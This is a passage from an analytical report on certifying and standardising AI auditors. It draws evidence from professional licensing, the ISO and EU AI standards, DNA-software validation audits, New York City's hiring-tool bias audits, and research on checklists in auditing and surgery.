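This is only a little better than the 40% chance of picking a competent person from all the applicants. Now suppose a practical exam passes 80% of the competent applicants and 10% of the others. It certifies 32 competent people and 6 incompetent ones:

32 / (32 + 6) ≈ 0.84

The chance rises to 84%, but the practical exam fails eight of the 40 competent applicants. Some may have had a bad day or been unable to set aside 24 hours for the exam because they look after children. If every employer insisted on the certificate, the field would lose these people.

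The multiple-choice exam is more useful for ruling people out. Of the 26 applicants it fails, only two are competent. This fits Graham's account of the ISTQB Foundation exam as a way to remove the most ignorant candidates. An issuer could also give the practical exam only to applicants who pass the multiple-choice exam, so examiners would mark 74 practical papers instead of 100. If an applicant's result on one exam did not affect the chance of passing the other, about 30 competent people and four others would pass both, so someone who passed both would have an 89% chance of being competent.

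The chance that someone who passes is competent depends as much on the mix of applicants as on the exam. If 80 of the 100 applicants were competent, that chance would be 86% with the same multiple-choice exam. ISACA's entry rules may have this effect, because everyone who sits its AI audit exam already has an auditing or accounting qualification. Its certificate holders could be good auditors even if the AI exam did little to separate strong candidates from weak ones.

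AI tools complicate practical exams too. OffSec encourages candidates to use AI throughout and warns that those who don't will probably struggle. This is realistic, since red-teamers use AI at work. But if better tools raised the pass rate among incompetent applicants from 10% to 40%, the chance that a certificate holder was competent would fall from 84% to 57%. Some of the additional certificate holders might do the job adequately with the same tools. OffSec would then have to decide how much skill candidates must have themselves, and keep making the exam harder accordingly.

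All these rates are invented. An issuer knows how many people pass its exam, but it can't calculate these probabilities without an independent measure of who is competent.

### When a certificate marks inexperience

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 people from firms that audit algorithms, organisations that evaluate models, standards bodies, and organisations that train or certify practitioners. Nearly all thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, partly because practitioners could use it to show clients the quality of their work.

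This support is weak evidence that certificates work, because several interviewees had an interest in the answer. The participants who agreed to be named include the heads of BABL AI and ForHumanity, as well as the IAPP. They generally wanted governments or national accreditation schemes to back certification, but they disagreed on who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. The doubts are more credible because some came from people who would gain from certification. One said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it was hard to tell them apart.

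Another interviewee pointed out that many people in the field already have plenty of expertise and don't need a certificate. Groves and colleagues conclude that if established evaluators don't bother to apply, a certificate could become a sign that its holder is new to the work.

The effect could be large. Suppose a field has 100 evaluators, of whom 40 are competent, but 30 of the competent ones never apply for the certificate because they already have enough clients. The other 70 take the multiple-choice exam described above. About 46 pass, of whom only nine or ten are competent. That is roughly one in five, compared with more than half of the evaluators without a certificate. An employer who hired only certified evaluators would do worse than one who hired only uncertified ones, even though the exam still does somewhat separate good applicants from bad ones.

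Groves and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not report that it has happened. English accountants avoided it in 1880 by admitting established practitioners based on their experience. An AI certificate could likewise benefit from the reputations of experienced evaluators, but employers would then learn even less about the exam from the certificate.

Interviewees also raised the problem of how broad a certificate should be. Someone with a general certificate might wrongly assume they were qualified to assess AI in banking or medicine, and might approve a system whose dangers only a specialist would recognise. But a certificate tied to one kind of system or one law may soon be out of date. One interviewee wanted a certificate general enough to imply competence as the field changes, but precise enough to be meaningful.

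Groves and colleagues propose splitting certification into modular tracks. An evaluator might earn one certificate in technical testing and later add others in risk management or law. Privacy specialists already build up credentials this way, often starting with a general IAPP certificate and adding one in healthcare. One interviewee also suggested separate levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. A demanding upper level could reduce the stigma of inexperience by giving established evaluators a certificate worth earning.

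Tracks would suit the way evaluators work. Interviewees thought one person was unlikely to have deep technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a team should combine all three. An employer could audit the pharmacy's chatbot by pairing a certified tester with a pharmacist who has no AI credential. But each track would need enough candidates to pay for writing and updating its exam. The American licensing exam for software engineers failed for lack of candidates, and a track in, say, evaluating chemical-weapons risks might attract even fewer. Modular certificates would also have the weaknesses of the exams they used.

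### Licences and voluntary certificates

Economists treat a voluntary certificate mainly as information. Buyers who cannot judge an evaluator's skill may refuse to pay extra for it, which gives skilled evaluators less reason to stay in the field. A trustworthy certificate helps buyers identify skilled evaluators, but buyers are still free to hire someone without one.

A compulsory licence prevents buyers from hiring unlicensed workers. This can protect people who would otherwise hire someone incompetent, but it also shrinks the supply of workers and tends to raise prices, so some buyers go without the service. A licence is worth having only if the improvement in quality outweighs these drawbacks, whereas a voluntary certificate can be useful if it merely identifies better people. In practice, a certificate that every large client demands works much like a licence.

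### A fifth year of study for accountants

Accounting is a good test of whether tougher entry requirements raise quality. American states used to license certified public accountants with about 120 semester hours of university credit, the usual amount for a four-year degree. Florida began requiring 150 hours in 1983, and other states followed over the next few decades. Students effectively needed a fifth year, though they could often spend much of it on subjects other than accounting.

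*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) compared states that had adopted the requirement with states that had not yet done so. The requirement deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones, and the number of people taking the accountancy exam for the first time fell by about 15%. Accountants who qualified under the new rules, after longer study, did no better on measures of success in the labour market than those who qualified under the old rules. The two groups also left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about equally well.

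This is fairly strong evidence that the extra year kept people out without producing noticeably better accountants. It is weaker evidence about audit quality, because promotions and writing are only indirect signs of whether an accountant would notice a false invoice. The extra year was also added to a system that already required an exam, a degree and supervised experience, so the evidence cannot show what would happen if a state abolished all of these requirements or if AI auditing introduced its first one.

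States have recently begun to relax the rule, largely because they are short of accountants. In January 2025 Ohio passed a law letting people qualify with an ordinary bachelor's degree and two years of experience if they pass the exam. Well over a dozen other states passed similar laws that year. The usual 150-hour route requires one year of experience, so the new one in effect replaces a year of classes with a year of work. AI evaluators have a stronger reason to do the same, since much of their skill comes from reading real outputs. But it is too early to know whether accountants who take this route do better or worse work.

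### Licensed plumbers and licensed midwives

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied how customers respond to licences, using data from a large American website where homeowners hire workers such as plumbers, electricians and painters. Workers could submit proof of a licence, which the site displayed after checking it. The time this took let the researchers compare how customers treated the same worker before and after the licence appeared. The licence had little effect on whom customers hired, while prices and reviews mattered much more. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for such work, only about 1% mentioned licensing among their main reasons for choosing someone.

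The researchers also compared places and trades with stricter and looser licensing laws. Stricter laws were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied, judging by their ratings and whether they used the site again.

Ratings measure the quality of a paint job reasonably well but that of electrical work poorly, because a homeowner may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring later causes a fire. They would be even worse for AI audits, because the client is often the developer, who may prefer a lenient auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The finding that customers pay more attention to reviews than to licences may not apply to AI audits, since a company that commissions one can seldom read hundreds of reviews by earlier clients. It might therefore rely on a certificate more than homeowners rely on a licence.

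Licensing has sometimes saved lives. In the early twentieth century, midwives attended a large share of American births, and in many places anyone could do the work. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared states and cities that introduced midwife licences at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

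The contrast with the 150-hour rule makes sense because accountants were already trained and tested when states added another year of study, while many midwives had no formal training, and those who learned basic hygiene could prevent fatal infections. AI auditing resembles early midwifery in that anyone can enter it and standards vary widely. But nobody has yet identified a simple practice, like handwashing, that every AI auditor could learn and that would clearly prevent serious harm. Until someone does, a licence would require people to learn things of uncertain value and would keep some capable evaluators out.

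### A voluntary certificate that did predict good work

The closest parallel to a good AI certificate may be one for American schoolteachers. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards certifies experienced teachers who apply voluntarily. Applicants submit videos of their lessons and essays about their teaching, which trained assessors score.

*National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness* (Cantrell, Fullerton and colleagues, 2008) tested these scores in Los Angeles by comparing teachers who had applied for the certificate with colleagues who had not. The researchers randomly assigned classes to the teachers so that the best teachers would not systematically get the best pupils. Pupils of highly rated applicants learned more than pupils of the comparison teachers, while pupils of poorly rated applicants learned less. Pupils of successful applicants scored about 0.2 standard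 deviations higher on tests than pupils of unsuccessful applicants, a substantial difference for one year of teaching. The researchers thought the board could still improve its predictions by changing how it scored applications.

The certificate seems to have identified good teachers without making them better. Goldhaber and Anthony (2007), in *Can Teacher Quality Be Effectively Assessed?*, studied teachers in North Carolina and also found that the board tended to certify the more effective applicants, but they found no evidence that going through the process improved teaching. This difference might not matter to an employer choosing whom to hire, but it should matter to a government hoping to spread skill through certification.

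This result is encouraging for certificates that examine samples of real work, as Kaner's proposed portfolio for software testers would have done. An AI auditor could submit old audit reports with confidential details removed, or record a testing session and explain each decision. Two differences make the result less encouraging for AI auditing. Teaching changes slowly, while an AI auditor's best work from two years ago may concern systems that nobody uses any more. The researchers could also check the board's judgement against pupils' test results, whereas AI auditing has no routine record of which audits turned out to be right.

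### How an issuer could test its own certificate

An issuer could create such a record at modest cost by counting how many planted errors each person finds in a set of chatbot answers. Suppose the share of errors found has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people. A study comparing 36 certificate holders with 36 equally experienced people without the certificate would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points. The answers should include types of error that the syllabus doesn't mention, or the study would mainly measure how well people remember the course.

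The issuer could find out whether its training improves skill by admitting applicants to the course in random order and testing everyone after the first group had finished. If people who had taken the course found no more errors than those still waiting, the certificate could still help employers identify good evaluators, but the issuer should stop claiming that its training produces them.

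## Do audit standards make AI audits better, or only easier to pass?

A standard sets out how to do an audit or what its result must satisfy, unlike a certificate, which covers a person's qualifications. Standards help buyers compare audits and help a second team repeat them. But the best-known AI standard is mostly about how a company manages its AI. Researchers have also found that audits of DNA software in American crime laboratories and of hiring software in New York City could satisfy the rules while leaving out important tests.

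### Which standards cover outputs?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. An auditor using it to assess a pharmacy chain that runs a chatbot would ask who is responsible for the chatbot, how the company assessed the risks, and how it monitors the chatbot after release. The auditor might read the company's test records but could finish without asking the chatbot any questions. The audit can be more thorough, since AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that technical experts may support the auditors, and points to other standards for measuring performance.

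ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the firms that certify organisations against ISO 42001, including their auditors' skills, their independence and procedures. BSI (2025) presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, though BSI sells ISO 42001 certification and gains if buyers trust that certification. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) warns that ISO 42006 applies only to audits of management systems, although people sometimes assume it covers every kind of AI audit.

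In September 2025 UKAS was close to accrediting its first seven certifiers, including BSI's certification business, and 12 more had applied. UKAS watches certifiers at work, certifiers examine a company's procedures, and the company tests its own chatbot. Neither UKAS nor the certifier needs to read any of the chatbot's answers. Brown considers management audits valuable but thinks most current research on AI auditing is about independently confirming that a particular system behaves as its developer claims.

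The ISO/IEC 42119 series comes closer to this because it deals with testing. Part 2, published in 2025, explains how to apply ISO 29119, the standard that divided software testers, to AI systems. Parts on red teaming and on assessing text that models generate from prompts were still drafts at the end of that year. The International Network's guidance on automated tests also deals with outputs, but it is advice, not a formal standard.

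Companies selling high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have a strong reason to follow the European standards, because once the standards are adopted, regulators will presume that a company following them complies with the matching parts of the AI Act. Groves and colleagues explain that the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's broad requirements into detailed ones. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their first draft to reach public consultation came out that October and covered quality management. They planned a separate standard on accuracy and robustness.

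The Act sometimes also requires an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), this body examines the technical documentation and how the developer built the system. How closely it looks at outputs will depend heavily on the accuracy standard.

| Document | What someone following it examines | How much of this is output |
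|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI policies, responsibilities and monitoring | Perhaps some test records |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certifier's skills, independence and procedures | None directly |
| ISO/IEC 42119, part 2 | How a team plans, runs and records tests of an AI system | A large part |
| Draft European standard on quality management | A developer's procedures for meeting the AI Act | Mostly test records |

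Auditors testing a finished product also have few established measures. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 57% of responsible AI measures applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. A standard for auditing the pharmacy's chatbot would have to cover the model, the search system and the leaflets it retrieves.

### The case for standards

Suppose one auditor reports that a pharmacy's chatbot answered 98% of dosage questions correctly, and another reports 91% for a rival chatbot. The first auditor may have asked only about healthy adults, while the second included children and people with liver disease. A buyer cannot tell which chatbot is better unless both auditors used comparable questions and counted errors the same way. A shared standard would make the figures comparable and let another team repeat either audit.

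Interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study agreed more strongly on the need for standards than on anything else. One auditor explained that when a requirement is clear, the auditor knows what to look for and the company knows what evidence to provide. Several also thought standards protected an auditor's independence, because an auditor whose client objects to a finding can point to a rule that neither of them wrote.

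Without shared rules, clients may "shop around" for a lenient auditor, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass. An audit firm with strict independence rules may therefore lose business to less careful competitors. A mandatory standard would reduce this disadvantage only if it ruled out lenient audits, and it would not remove the incentive to lie. Gujarat's pollution auditors had exact legal limits to check against and still filed false reports when the factories they audited chose and paid them.

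The interviewees agreed much less about who should write the standards. As with certification, several suggested their own organisations. Interviewees also disagreed about whether a weak standard is better than none. Some thought it would at least get companies used to audits, while others feared that even a short period of empty compliance would discredit the field.

### When minimal effort counts as compliance

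ISO 42001 was the interviewees' main example of a weak standard. They complained that some of its criteria require only that a company have a process, however well or badly it carries that process out. One auditor said that a company could meet certain criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount", and that a standard is not much use "if I could build a Walmart between the two".

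Suppose two pharmacies must assess how their chatbots could affect patients. One writes a page saying that wrong advice could cause harm and that staff will monitor complaints. The other has pharmacists read 2,000 real conversations, finds that the chatbot often fails to ask about liver disease, and changes it. Both pharmacies would pass an audit that checks only whether they completed an assessment.

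This criticism is fair when ISO 42001 is treated as evidence about outputs, but less fair to the standard itself, which has to suit companies of every size and kind. A certificate can still show that somebody is responsible for the chatbot and that the company has a way of handling complaints. But patients or buyers may take it to mean that someone has checked the chatbot's answers.

Some interviewees wanted more specific standards for particular uses of AI. One compared this to the development of building codes, which eventually defined terms as exact as "triple-pane glass". Another suggested starting with templates for common uses, such as hiring or content moderation, where people already understand the main concerns. Auditors could then adapt a template for finding abusive social media posts to check a chatbot's replies.

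### Five audits of DNA software

The most detailed evidence about vague standards comes from forensic science. Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that may contain several people's DNA. An analyst enters data from the crime scene, a suspect's DNA profile, and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, and the software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

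Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory must test it to find out which kinds of sample it handles reliably. Two federal courts have excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, sets requirements for these tests. At least one court has treated compliance with it as a reason to admit the software's results.

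Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treated the laboratories' tests as audits. They analysed all five reports in a public repository, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. All five concerned STRmix. They listed every requirement in ASB 018 and read ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. On that reading, all five audits complied.

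They then compared the audits with the aims they found in the standard and its factsheet. The audits fell short at every stage, from choosing what to test to reporting the results:

- **Expectations.** ASB 018 defines validation as testing against "predetermined specifications" but does not require laboratories to write any. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked people to samples up to 1.3% of the time (false positives) and missed true contributors up to 16% of the time (false negatives). The report concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never said what rates would be acceptable.
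- **Amount of testing.** The standard asks for "sufficient" studies without defining the word. To check how much results varied between repeated runs, Maryland used one sample containing four people's DNA, while New York's later audit used eight samples containing between two and five people's DNA.
- **Judgement.** One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample, although setting such limits was a main purpose of the audit.
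- **Reporting.** The reports often described their test samples only as "varying" in important respects, so an outsider could not tell exactly what the laboratory had tested.

### How vague wording led to a missing test

The wording of ASB 018 allowed a serious omission concerning the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA a sample contains. Analysts often get this number wrong, and an error can change the result. In New York's later audit, they underestimated it for 25 of the 40 samples that contained five people's DNA. Several of the software's false negatives came from samples where analysts had underestimated the number.

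The standard covers the software's performance and the analyst's estimate separately. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and similar measures under one requirement and evaluate the inputs that users choose under another. They must also "consider" the effect of estimating too many or too few contributors.

A laboratory that prepares its own test samples knows the true number of contributors. It can meet the accuracy requirement by entering that number and measuring how often the software is wrong. It can then meet the requirements on user inputs by entering a wrong number for a few samples and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls. The standard does not require it to measure how often the software is wrong when an analyst has to estimate the number, as happens in real cases. The audits from Maryland and Palm Beach used the true number in their main tests of error rates.

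Jin and colleagues give clearer evidence of what ASB 018 permits than of its effect on audits. Three of the five audits were finished before the standard existed, and only Maryland's report claimed to comply with it. A strict assessor might have failed some of the five reports. The repository holds only a few of the laboratories' audits, and two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving DNA software. Still, four of the five reports could comply without any sign that the laboratory had used the standard, so a laboratory could adopt it without changing its practice.

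This makes audit washing easier, which means using a weak audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system. A judge who hears that an audit complied with a recognised standard may not ask what the laboratory tested. The study reveals an opportunity for audit washing rather than a proven case, because it does not show that STRmix itself is inadequate.

Jin and colleagues make three main recommendations. Standards writers should state the outcome they want at each stage of an audit and check whether the requirements would produce it. They should specify who must do each task, the minimum required, and which preliminary steps the auditor must complete. They should also involve people other than the standard's users. For example, laboratories may prefer flexible rules that save time, while defence lawyers want enough detail to challenge the results. A standard that fits easily with what laboratories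 already do will be popular, but it may do little more than make existing practice look official.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took the opposite approach by prescribing an exact measure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, and then divides each share by the highest one. The result is called the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

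Selection rate for men = 50 / 100 = 0.50

Selection rate for women = 40 / 100 = 0.40

Impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply.

One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues pointed out that the measure also doesn't show whether the tool picks suitable people. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would get ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. Some auditors used test data with randomly generated candidate scores, so their results don't show how the real tool treats anyone.

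For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

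### What the published audits left out

Few employers have published audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law does not apply if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. *Null Compliance* calls the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

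Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.80, so the law did reveal some possible problems. But 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and the missing data can change the result considerably.

In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women could be as low as 40 out of 120, if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 60 out of 120, if it selected them all. The impact ratio, originally 0.80, would then be between 0.67 and 1. When the researchers made the same kind of calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That calculation is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the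 missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors did not always apply even this simple formula correctly. The law compares each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements. In November 2026 WilmerHale's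 *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described the responsible agency as increasingly aggressive, with a new commissioner, more money and more staff. If the agency enforces Local Law 144 as aggressively, researchers will have a better chance to see what the law can achieve.

### Exact rules and flexible rules

ASB 018 has sensible aims but lets laboratories avoid the tests that would meet them. Better wording could fix much of this. Local Law 144 requires a definite calculation, but the result can have little to do with whether the tool is fair or useful, so an auditor who followed the law perfectly could still miss serious bias. The law's definition of which tools it covers is also loose.

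Exact rules let outsiders catch mistakes. Gerchick and colleagues knew that a ratio above 1 was inconsistent with the law's definition. But Jin and colleagues could not say whether a laboratory had tested the right range of samples, because no laboratory had stated its intended range.

Anyone writing a standard for the pharmacy's chatbot faces the same choice. The standard could require auditors to ask 200 published questions and pass any chatbot that gets 195 right. Anybody could check the result, but developers could train their models on the questions, and the test would miss new kinds of error. A standard that required auditors to "address the accuracy of medical advice" would not go out of date, but an auditor could meet it by asking two questions.

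As a compromise, a standard could specify exactly what auditors must decide and disclose, while leaving them some choice over how to test. It could require every auditor to name the patients and medicines covered, set a maximum acceptable error rate before testing, and publish the result alongside that limit. A children's hospital and a pharmacy could then choose different questions and limits, and readers could see whether each chatbot had met the limit set for it.

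### Minimum tests, stated outcomes and expiry dates

Setting a minimum amount of testing would make words such as "sufficient" less vague. If a chatbot answers 30 dosage questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 correct answers in a row, the upper limit is about 1%. These figures assume that the auditor picked the questions at random from those that patients ask, so the standard would have to specify how questions are chosen as well as how many are asked.

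Auditors may do only the minimum a standard requires. Nearly every audit under Local Law 144 covered only the race and sex categories the law lists, although employers could also discriminate by age or disability. Jin and colleagues advise standards writers to work out the least an auditor could do to comply. A committee could go further and pay someone to design the least thorough audit its draft would allow, then tighten the wording wherever that audit missed something important.

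Stated outcomes would help only if standards required them. The factsheet for ASB 018 explained that audits should establish the range of DNA profiles for which the software works, but the standard did not require laboratories to state that range. An AI standard could require each audit to end with a list of which uses of the chatbot the evidence supports and which it does not. An auditor who had tested only adult doses would then have to say that parents should not rely on the chatbot for their children.

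A company could still weaken this requirement by persuading its auditor to set a generous limit, such as one wrong dose in ten. Publishing the limit would at least let others criticize it, and patients and pharmacists could help choose a better one. Setting the limit before the test also matters, because otherwise an auditor could see a 16% error rate and then decide that it was expected.

Local Law 144 offers some evidence on expiry dates, since it bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up audits from 2024 for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so the employer had renewed the audit without learning much about the tool's recent behaviour. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, which made it harder to see what had changed.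 Expiry dates therefore need to be combined with rules requiring auditors to use recent data and companies to keep earlier reports available.

Brundage and colleagues proposed that an audit's conclusion should expire once its conditions no longer hold. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, this rule matters more than a fixed expiry date. The auditor could define in advance which changes count, perhaps as any update after which the chatbot fails a short repeat test. Otherwise the company would have a reason to call every update minor.

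Standards can also go out of date. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publishing it, which is reasonable for a rule that auditors must set their limits before testing but slow for a list of known ways to make a chatbot misbehave. Committees could put lasting duties in the main document and current test methods in an annex that lapses every year unless they renew it. Yearly renewal would cost money, and committees might have to rely on volunteers who stand to profit from the standard, as critics said happened with ISO 29119.

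## Do checklists and automation weaken an evaluator's judgement?

Auditors often receive standards as a checklist, or as software that does part of the work. Either can keep an evaluator from forgetting a step, but evaluators may also stop looking for what the checklist omits, or lose the ability to do what the software does for them. Experiments with financial auditors suggest that checklists can weaken judgement about fraud. It is harder to tell whether automation destroys skill or only makes people less attentive while they are using it.

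### Red flags and fraud

Audit firms often give their staff a list of "red flags", signs that a company's managers may be falsifying the accounts, such as a weak board of directors. In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus asked auditors to assess the risk of fraud at a company, some with a red-flags questionnaire and some without. Wood reports in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that the questionnaire made no significant difference when the company was honest. When it was fraudulent, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who did not.

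In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud and asked them to rate the risk and then plan an audit. Some received a standard risk checklist, and some a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made set of procedures. Those with the checklist again gave lower risk ratings. Those with the standard programme planned audits that were less likely to expose the fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing than the others to consult a fraud specialist.

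Auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more eager to consult a specialist. A checklist that makes fraud look less likely could therefore discourage auditors from consulting the person best able to find it.

Wood's explanation is that irrelevant details "dilute" the relevant ones. Suppose 5% of similar companies commit fraud, and an auditor finds two independent warning signs, each four times as common among fraudulent companies as among honest ones. The odds of fraud rise from 1:19 to 16:19, a probability of about 46%. Learning which holidays the company gives its staff should not change that figure. But people tend to compare a company with their picture of a typical fraudster, and any detail that doesn't match makes fraud seem less likely. A list of red flags encourages this comparison.

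To test the idea, Wood asked 140 senior auditors, who averaged just over three years' experience, to assess an imaginary publisher of college textbooks. Irrelevant details lowered the ratings more among auditors who had a red-flags list, even when the case contained strong signs of fraud. Experience may protect people from the underlying bias. Wood cites a 1999 experiment by Shelton in which irrelevant information swayed senior auditors but not the managers and partners above them, though no one in that experiment used a list.

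Someone checking the pharmacy's chatbot could make the same mistake. An answer that passes checks for tone, sources and layout may seem safe, although those checks don't show whether the chatbot should have asked about liver disease.

All three experiments used written cases and measured ratings or plans, so they don't show how many real frauds a list would cause auditors to miss. Unaided auditors also set a low standard. Bourke and Van Peursem (2004), in *Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, point out that most auditors have never knowingly come across fraud by managers. They describe a statistical model by Bell and Carcello that combined six risk factors, including rapid growth and evasive managers, and assessed fraud risk significantly more accurately than practising auditors did. The problem with a checklist may therefore be that it leaves each auditor to decide how to weigh the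 ticked items together. But a formula's weights have to come from past cases, so an evaluator could build one for wrong doses but not for a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. Such models also raise many false alarms, which leads auditors to ignore them.

A written prompt can improve judgement if it makes people reason about the case. In an experiment reported in the thesis *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, some auditors had to link the red flags to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. They identified more of the relevant fraud risks than auditors without this prompt. An equivalent prompt for the chatbot would be "How could a patient who believed this answer come to harm?"

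Rules about when to ask for help can also change how people judge the evidence. *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (Gold, Knechel and Wallage, 2010) reports two experiments with 208 Dutch audit managers and partners. Those required to consult an expert about possible fraud and follow the advice were more inclined to consult than those who could choose. They also rated the risk of fraud higher on the same evidence, apparently to justify the consultation. Requiring evaluators to send every seriously wrong answer to a pharmacist would probably bring in more expertise, but it might also change which answers they judged to be seriously wrong.

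### What surgical checklists achieve

The best-known case for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals, each in a different country, that had introduced it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* gives these as reductions of 47% and 36%, and describes evaluations of the checklist as overwhelmingly positive. But the study compared each hospital only with its own past, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the improvement.

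In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger comparison from Ontario, Canada. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, it covered 109,341 patients before hospitals adopted the checklist and 106,360 afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance. The figures are consistent with deaths falling by up to about a fifth, but not by nearly half.

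Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and the province required them to report how often they used the checklist. A surgical team can tick a box without confirming anything, so high reported use doesn't show that teams used the checklist properly.

Other studies leave the size of the benefit uncertain. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies, including an American one of 6,935 patients in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while deaths and the overall infection rate barely changed. The researchers had compared infection rates for seven kinds of surgery. With the usual 5% threshold, at least one of seven independent comparisons will look significant about 30% of the time even when nothing has changed. *Safety of surgery* found that meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, agreed that the checklist reduced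 deaths and complications. But it rated confidence in these meta-analyses as critically low, partly because most of the underlying studies were observational.

### When a list helps and when it misleads

A checklist helps people remember steps they already know they should take, such as confirming which knee to operate on. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and people remember each one 98% of the time. They will complete all ten only 82% of the time. If a checklist raises the figure for each step to 99.8%, they will complete all ten 98% of the time.

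Much of an evaluator's work is like this. Someone has to record the model's version and settings, turn on logging, and keep the tuning questions separate from the final ones. A checklist item to confirm that the test computer had every feature the software needed could have prevented the 33 failed trials in the science-gateway study.

Searching for faults is different, because nobody knows in advance everything the list should contain. An opponent can also learn the list. The Musica brothers forged the documents their auditors would check, and a developer could train a chatbot on an auditor's questions.

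Evaluators could get most of the benefit of a checklist by first reading the answers without it and writing down anything that worries them, then going through the list to catch what they forgot. The fraud experiments give reason to expect this order to work better, but they did not test it.

### The firm that forgot how to do its own accounts

People who use a checklist still do the work themselves, whereas software can take it over completely. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied what happened after software did this at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees.

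The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, which lose value each year. In the firm's country, companies' accounts and tax returns often treat this loss differently. The gap between the two sets of figures can grow for years, which makes its source hard to trace. In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced the tax forms. In 2015 its managers decided to replace it with a general accounting system that lacked these functions.

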